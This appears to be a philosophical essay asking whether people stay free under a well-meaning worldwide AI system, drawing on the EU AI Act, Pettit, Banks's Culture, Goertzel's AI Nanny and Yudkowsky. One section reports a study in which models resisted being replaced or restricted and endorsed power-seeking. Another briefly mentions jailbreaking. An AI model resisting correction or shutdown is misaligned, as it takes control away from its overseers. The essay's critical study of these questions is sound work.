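Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. The ban applies only when all of the following conditions are met. The AI system must use subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She must make a decision she would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm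 to her or to other people.

A second ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only if the AI materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

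These rules could well apply to a lender whose chatbot learned that Mara had lost her job, contacted her at two in the morning and lied about what renewing the loan would cost. They would not stop the lender from advertising honestly, since the Act's introductory text says that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. They also do not prohibit a ranking or default merely because it influences people.

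The requirement of significant harm leaves out much of what a well-meaning system might do. If it steers Mara into the call centre by approaching her on mornings when she is anxious, and the job suits her, it may have manipulated her without harming her in a way a court would recognise. The ban would be even harder to apply if the system lowered her hopes, because the change would take years, no single decision would stand out, and she would tell the court she was satisfied. A lawyer could argue that losing a better career is a significant financial harm, but would have to prove that she would have pursued it.

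A broader law could protect people from manipulation even when it does them no other harm. Sunstein discussed the case for a right not to be manipulated in an October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI*. With such a right, Mara could complain about how the system had influenced her without proving that she was worse off. But she would still have to find out that it had influenced her, and the system would hold most of the evidence.

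## Can people be free under a power that means well?

Suppose the system stops doing anything Mara could call manipulation or force. It shows her every vacancy she asks to see and explains its rankings. It asks before filing a claim, delivers her landlord's letters as they arrive, and warns her about a bad loan but lets her take it. But it still runs the payments and holds the records, so it could resume its old practices tomorrow and nobody could stop it. People disagree about whether that unused power makes Mara less free.

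### More options and nobody in the way

On one common view, Mara is freer than she has ever been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* traces this view to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who described negative liberty as freedom from interference by other people. The reformed system doesn't interfere with Mara and keeps swindlers from doing so. It also gives her new options, such as training for another trade without falling behind on the rent.

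The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a civilisation like this, called the Culture. About thirty trillion people live there, mostly in huge artificial habitats run by AI systems called Minds. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks writes that nothing is compulsory and there are no laws, only manners, which people enforce by not inviting offenders to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for life to stop him killing again. Anyone can propose a vote on any issue at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. If freedom means that nobody interferes, it is hard to think of a freer society.

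The AI researcher Goertzel (2011) argues in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* that nobody can halt technology, that its advance lets small groups do more damage with less money and skill, and that governments react too slowly to stop them. He therefore suggests building an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots, to keep people safe while they work out how to create something better. It would also help to abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death. Goertzel says that much of his personality rebels against the idea, but he compares the AI Nanny to government. He dislikes government too, but thinks people need it because armed gangs would control them more harshly without it.

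The Nanny would stop people from developing some technologies, so it would interfere more than Mara's reformed system. Goertzel includes two restraints that make this easier to accept. The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would have to give up control within 200 years.

Neither restraint is as reassuring as it sounds. The first would not protect Pavel if most people thought that talented bus cleaners should study engineering, and the Nanny itself would judge what people would oppose if they knew. Under the second, the Nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. Two hundred years is about eight generations, so nobody who had agreed to the arrangement would live to see it end unless the Nanny succeeded in abolishing death.

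### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) that a person is unfree if she is subject to someone else's will, even if that other person means well and leaves her alone. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and defines freedom as having no master.

Pettit reaches this view by way of two others. Thomas Hobbes thought that a person is unfree only if something stops her from doing what she wants. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. He thought a person is free only if every door is open to her, including those she doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that open doors aren't enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. Someone who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper lets her. Pettit calls the doorkeeper's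 power standby control, and Mara's system has it over nearly everything she does.

The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and rarely gives orders. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be fairly free, and he could become freer by studying his master's moods and keeping him happy. Similarly, Mara might notice that the system gives her fewer warnings when she sounds cheerful, and start sounding cheerful. It would be odd to say that she had gained freedom by reducing the warnings this way.

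The same reasoning applies to whole peoples. The English writer Joseph Priestley said in 1769 that Britain governed its American colonies lightly but still held them in servitude, because the power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

Parents are an obvious counterexample, since they have great power over their children and most people are glad of it. In *Democracy in America*, the French political thinker Tocqueville explains where the comparison fails. He feared in 1840 that democracies might produce a new kind of despotism, "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, but it would try to keep them in childhood forever. It would gladly work for their happiness, as long as it alone provided that happiness and decided what it consisted of. Some outward forms of liberty would remain.

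Tocqueville's picture of an overgrown government doesn't exactly fit the system, because the system wants people to develop. It would like Mara to write well and Pavel to become an engineer. But parents also prepare their children to stop obeying them. Mara could become a fine writer and Pavel could build bridges without either of them ever gaining a say over the system, and in that respect they would still be children at sixty.

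### Is it only the chance of interference that matters?

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that Pettit has found a separate kind of freedom. They and other critics think that concern about domination is just an obscure form of concern about how secure people are from interference. On this view, most masters are dangerous because they are likely to use their power. If a master almost certainly never will, his subjects have little to complain about.

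Suppose Mara makes 500 payments a year. Human officials, who must answer to a court, wrongly block one in 100, or five a year. The AI system could block any payment without restriction, but it wrongly blocks only one in 10,000, or one every twenty years. If freedom depends only on the chance of interference, Mara is far freer under the system.

Pettit replies that some ways of making interference unlikely are better than others. People with an unusually benevolent master may face little interference, but they still have a master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans want to make him less of a master, by limiting his power or making people less dependent on him, rather than improve his character.

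One reason to agree with Pettit is that the officials' error rate depends on courts and rules, while the system's depends on its own dispositions, which an update could change overnight. His critics can answer that the calculation should include the chance of a bad update. Courts don't offer certainty either, since judges and police could all stop enforcing the law. So on security alone, the difference between the officials and the system is one of degree.

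Mara still has less standing against the system than against an official. If an official blocks her rent payment, she can make him explain himself to a judge, but if the system does, she can only ask it to reconsider. Some people will care a great deal about this and others hardly at all, and we can't tell from the error rates who is right.

The chance of interference is also hard to rely on in practice, because nobody knows what it is. People can estimate how often officials abuse their power from the records of thousands of them. But there would be only one worldwide AI system, and after twenty good years people could infer little about the twenty-first if its designers had changed it in the meantime. People deciding whether to build such a system therefore have good reason to ask Pettit's question, even if they agree with Carter and Kramer about what freedom is.

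But the absence of domination isn't enough for a good life either. A community could regulate every detail of its members' lives by known rules that nobody can bend. The members would have no master, but few people would want to join them.

### One system and nowhere else to go

Mara can change banks if hers treats her badly, and she may be able to emigrate if her government does. Even people who never leave benefit, because a bank or government that expects to lose people has a reason to treat them better. A worldwide system has no such reason. It also has no neighbours whose citizens live differently, so people would find it hard to tell whether a problem was unavoidable or the system's fault.

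Banks thought geography mattered a great deal here. In his account, the Culture began when ships and habitats broke away from states and companies. They succeeded because anything that survives in space has to be nearly self-sufficient, which makes it hard to control from a distance. On a planet, a stronger power can surround a rebellious enclave. Mara lives on one planet with one provider, which is almost the opposite of the conditions that produced his free society.

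Suppose the system lets anyone leave, and Mara's life scores 8 out of 10 under it but would score 5 without it. She would have reason to leave if her score under the system fell below 5. Now suppose that over ten years she forgets how to manage her affairs, offices stop accepting handwritten forms, and employers recruit only through the system. Her life outside would now score 2. She still has the right to leave, but her treatment would have to get much worse before she had reason to use it.

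Pettit also thinks a person can't be free in a choice unless she is capable of taking each of the options. If Mara couldn't survive leaving, a right to leave would not make her free to leave.

People leave the Culture alone or as a group, and much depends on what they can take with them. A person who leaves alone for another civilisation loses access to the Culture's technology. Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, supervises the arrival to make sure the person doesn't start with too great an advantage over the locals. The Peace faction did much better. It split from the rest just before a war, when ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. Its members kept their homes and machines, and many never came back.

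Mara would be more like the person leaving alone. Her sister, her landlord and Jonas would still use the system, so it would read whatever she wrote to them. A town that left together, with its own clinic, bank and benefits office, would have a much better chance. But someone would have to keep those places running before anybody wanted to leave, and they would look like a waste of money while the system worked well.

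### Whose efforts decide what happens

Even people who never want to leave may want their own choices to make a difference. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his warnings about AI, describes in *Free to Optimize* two ways strong help can weaken people. They may stop trying because they expect someone to rescue them, as some heirs to large fortunes do. Or the help may be so thorough that the outcome no longer depends on their choices.

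He imagines a powerful AI that wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 and gives her $250. She seems to have done nearly all the work, but if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the whole million. Let *e* be what she earns and *F* what she ends up with. Under this policy

*F* = max(*e*, 1,000,000)

so nothing she earns below a million makes any difference. Now suppose that the AI gives her a million whatever she does:

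*F* = 1,000,000 + *e*

The second AI gives her 4,000 times as much money as the first, but every dollar she earns now adds a dollar to what she has. Yudkowsky thinks the second AI interferes less with her life.

This choice would involve a sacrifice for Mara, because a top-up would protect her better in a bad month than a fixed payment but give her less influence over her income in an ordinary one. Suppose the system tops up her income to 2,000 a month. If she earns 1,500, she has 2,000, the same as if she had not worked. If the system instead pays everyone a fixed 800, she has 2,300 when she earns 1,500, so working raises her income. But in a month when she earns nothing, she has only 800 and may lose her flat. A larger fixed payment would solve this but cost much more.

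Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful AI should improve the rules people live by and otherwise stay out of their lives. People build aeroplanes by learning how gravity works, not by praying for an exception to it, and he thinks they could plan their lives around better social rules in the same way if the rules were stable and easy to understand. He compares this with courts that follow precedent so that people can predict the law. But good social rules are rarely as simple as gravity. A rule that protects tenants who miss the rent because of illness has to define illness, and Yudkowsky himself complains that no one can know all the laws that exist now. Somebody also has to choose the rules, and an AI that chose them for everyone would still have a great deal of power.

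In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky applies a similar concern to the Culture. He compares its Minds to Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children are supposed to be the heroes of the war against the White Witch, but Aslan could have won it without them. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds would take the main part in the story even if they never meddled, and he asks whether people wouldn't prefer the same health and wealth without them. Banks accepts part of this, writing that humans are unnecessary for running the Culture's starships and have a status aboard "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He also says that the Culture's people need Contact's good works to feel useful, if only at second hand. Yudkowsky doesn't think these works can meet that need, because a Mind could do the same good faster.

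But many people already live happily without a major role in history. Banks told Strange Horizons, an online magazine, that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better. Pavel still matters to his sister's children, who want him to visit however clever the system is. This reply works better for private life than for politics, because a vote matters only if it can change what happens. In the Culture, a supervising machine, such as the Mind that runs a habitat (its Hub), usually carries out what people vote for. Banks says that the levers of power there are widely distributed "and very short". He adds that on the starships even the most arrogant Minds at least pretend to listen.

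### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has to keep them reasonably content. If AI takes over more of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, and people will have fewer ways to put pressure on institutions.

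A town might stop governing itself through steps that each look sensible. Suppose Mara's town council asks the system to draft its budget. The draft is good, and for a few years the councillors amend it and usually make it worse. Then they stop. Later, hardly anyone stands for election, because the council has nothing to decide. Nobody has broken a law or told a lie. The town still votes every four years, so it keeps something much like the outward forms of liberty that Tocqueville described.

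In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) assumes that an AI acts in humanity's best interests and argues that people lose their autonomy anyway. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them in her own interests. Once the AI makes better decisions than people do, he argues, they can either decide for themselves and get worse results, or follow its advice and become something like slaves.

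This conclusion depends on Krook's strong assumptions that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy, and that people will keep handing over decisions until it seems illogical to make any themselves. But if choosing her own work is part of what Mara wants, it isn't illogical for her to choose it and do slightly worse. Many of the people Mihale-Wilson surveyed wanted to hand over only part of a task. The comparison with conservatorship does show an important gap, though. A court can remove an ordinary conservator it has appointed, but if the system became conservator for everybody, nothing above it could end the arrangement.

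Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop serving people, while Krook worries that an AI will serve them too well. If the system's goodwill lasts, the first problem may never arise, because the system would look after people whether or not it needed them. If its goodwill fails, people will have few ways to respond. Withholding their work will have no effect because nobody will need it, and they won't be able to take back offices that none of them knows how to run.

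### How far can people rely on the goodwill?

Goertzel expects the goodwill to last. He argues that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology rather than all intelligent systems, and that a system built to pursue certain goals has no particular reason to turn selfish. But those goals could be wrong even if the system never abandons them, and Goertzel admits that nobody has a perfect way to specify them. He would tell the Nanny to stay open to the possibility that it has misunderstood its instructions, but he concedes that it could misunderstand that instruction too.

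There may also be no complete set of human values to give an AI. In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, Perry (2023) argues that what people value depends on their surroundings, and that people who think they fully understand their own values will surprise themselves in a sufficiently new environment. She thinks that asking how to make an AI benevolent already hands it decisions that belong to people. She prefers tools that help people think, such as a chatbot that talks with a young man who is miserable because a girl didn't laugh at his jokes. It asks when else he has felt like this until he notices a pattern. This doesn't require the chatbot to judge what is good for him. Such a tool would help Mara on a bad night, but it wouldn't stop a forged request for the rent, because a tool that stops payments has to act on some assumption about what its user wants.

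Even if designers could give an AI good character, it might not accept human control. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models on three constitutions, sets of written principles that guide how a model revises its answers during training. The virtuous constitution was based on Aristotle's ethics and called for honesty, justice, excellence and autonomy. The subordinate one was based on his account of "natural slaves" and called for obedience to human authority. The third contained general principles for being helpful and harmless.

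The researchers then used 779 items to test whether each model would endorse statements expressing a desire for power and independence, such as wanting as much influence as possible. With larger models, they also compared how the virtuous and subordinate versions behaved. In 50 scenarios, a user pressed the model to give something up, such as its access to computing. In another 240, the model read in staff emails that its organisation planned to replace or restrict it, and the researchers recorded how often it acted against the plan.

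The virtuous models endorsed the most statements of this kind and the subordinate models the fewest. The virtuous models also resisted more than the subordinate ones in both sets of scenarios. The more virtuous training a model with the general training then received, the more such statements it endorsed, while more subordinate training made it endorse fewer. The subordinate models, however, were the most willing to help with harmful requests, such as making weapons or harassing someone, while the virtuous models refused them about as reliably as the general ones did.

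The paper's title is more alarming than its findings. Acting against a plan could mean blackmail, but it could also mean asking the organisation to think again, which many people would want a conscientious assistant to do. The virtuous constitution also included praise for autonomy and self-worth, so it isn't surprising that models trained on it objected to outside control. A constitution with humility as its chief virtue might have had a different effect. Del Pinal and colleagues point out that the dispositions they measured would give a very capable AI more independence and more potential to control people, though such an AI might still treat people well. But they add that whether people went on flourishing "would not be entirely up to us", as Pettit would also say of life under a kindly master.

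Obedience wouldn't solve the problem, because whoever could give orders to an obedient worldwide system would have its power. Developers also can't yet count on getting the obedience they intend, because users can often jailbreak a trained model, which means getting it to break its developers' rules, by rewording a request or presenting it as part of a story.

### What each safeguard would cost

If nobody can guarantee the system's goodwill, people can still limit its power over them or their dependence on it, but either way they give up some of the protection that made the system attractive.

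If Mara could turn to several independent systems, no single one could refuse her for good. Suppose there are five, and each wrongly refuses one reasonable request in ten. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five refuse the same request is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they are copies of one model, the chance is still one in ten. But having several independent systems would also make it easier for her to get a ruinous loan in a bad week. If each independently stops such a loan nine times out of ten, the chance that all five stop it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and a determined borrower or lender needs only one to let it through. Swindlers could also try the same trick on each system's users before the systems warned one another, and systems that compete for users may tell them what they like to hear.

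Rival systems could also watch one another. In Banks's novels, the Minds protect people's private thoughts mainly by shunning any Mind that reads them without permission. This protects people from one bad Mind, but not from something that most of the Minds want. Goertzel's Nanny would rule out even this limited protection, because it would have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its goals.

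If people could revoke the system's authority, it would no longer have standby control over them. Pettit's example is Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, even if she pleads for it sooner. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he has no arbitrary power over her, because he is following her instructions and she can end the arrangement. Mara could give the system authority to stop certain loans on the same terms. However, some people will cancel their protection just before they need it, or because a swindler has talked them into it. A day's notice prevents some of these cancellations, but not when the swindler is willing to wait.

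People also have to be able to revoke the system's control without its help. If Mara can end its control over her bank account only by asking it to stop, she is relying on it to comply. The bank would need its own way to cut the connection.

Revoking the whole system is harder, since people would have to do it together. If only a few officials could switch it off, they would become everyone's masters. If everybody had an equal vote, as Pettit would want, Mara would have one vote among some eight billion, and so almost no control over what happens to her own loan. She needs a personal power to revoke the system's control over her own affairs, as well as a shared power to revoke the whole system. A vote to switch it off could also stop benefit payments and fraud checks for people who had voted to keep it.

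A right of appeal to a human would give a person the final decision instead of the system. It would help Mara with the blocked loan, because she knows about the block and can argue against it. It would not help with a letter held overnight, which would arrive before anyone had read her appeal, or with steering she never noticed. Appeals would also bring back human delay and prejudice, and a stranger would have to read about Mara's debts.

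A worldwide appeals service would be large but feasible. If the system made one important decision a week for each of eight billion people, and one in a thousand of them appealed, there would be eight million appeals a week. If each reviewer handled 40 a week, the service would need 200,000 reviewers. Keeping them independent would be harder. If they relied on the system's summary of each case, they would mostly confirm its decisions. They would need to investigate some cases from the beginning without the system's help, both to check its work and to maintain their own skills.

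Published rules would take away the system's discretion. On one republican account, power isn't arbitrary if rules that everyone knows reliably control it. Mara could predict what the system would do and plan around it, as Yudkowsky wants, but swindlers would read the rules too. If the system checked every payment over 500 to a new account, they would ask for 490. Rules also fit individuals badly, so the system would lose much of its ability to treat Mara differently from a neighbour who has the same income but also a gambling problem. Adding an exception for every such case would produce the mass of small, complicated rules that Tocqueville feared. The rules would have to be few enough for Mara to read, so some would treat her worse than a well-informed friend would.

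On another restrictive republican account, it matters who controls the power as well as whether rules control it. Open rules that the system wrote for itself and could rewrite next month would satisfy neither account. Mara would need to know that the system couldn't change the rules alone.

Being able to live without the system would make people less dependent on it, and the other safeguards rely on this ability. People won't revoke a system they can't survive without, and reviewers can't check work they no longer understand. People lose this ability if they don't use it. A town might spend one week a year without the system, paying bills at a counter and claiming benefits by telephone. That week, some people would pay swindlers, and others would miss a deadline or spend a bad night alone. The town could reduce the harm by leaving emergency care and the largest payments under the system's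 protection, but it would learn less about handling those without the system.

The town can make people take part for the sake of other people's freedom, even though this resembles the paternalism of refusing to write Mara's letters. If it requires the exercise so that everyone keeps a real power to switch the system off, it is asking Mara to help protect that freedom, much as a court does when it calls her for jury duty. That would justify teaching her enough to do her share, but not making her good at everything, and not everyone would need the same skills. Mara ran the town's dispatch desk for eleven years, so she could run it for the week while someone else dealt with the forms.
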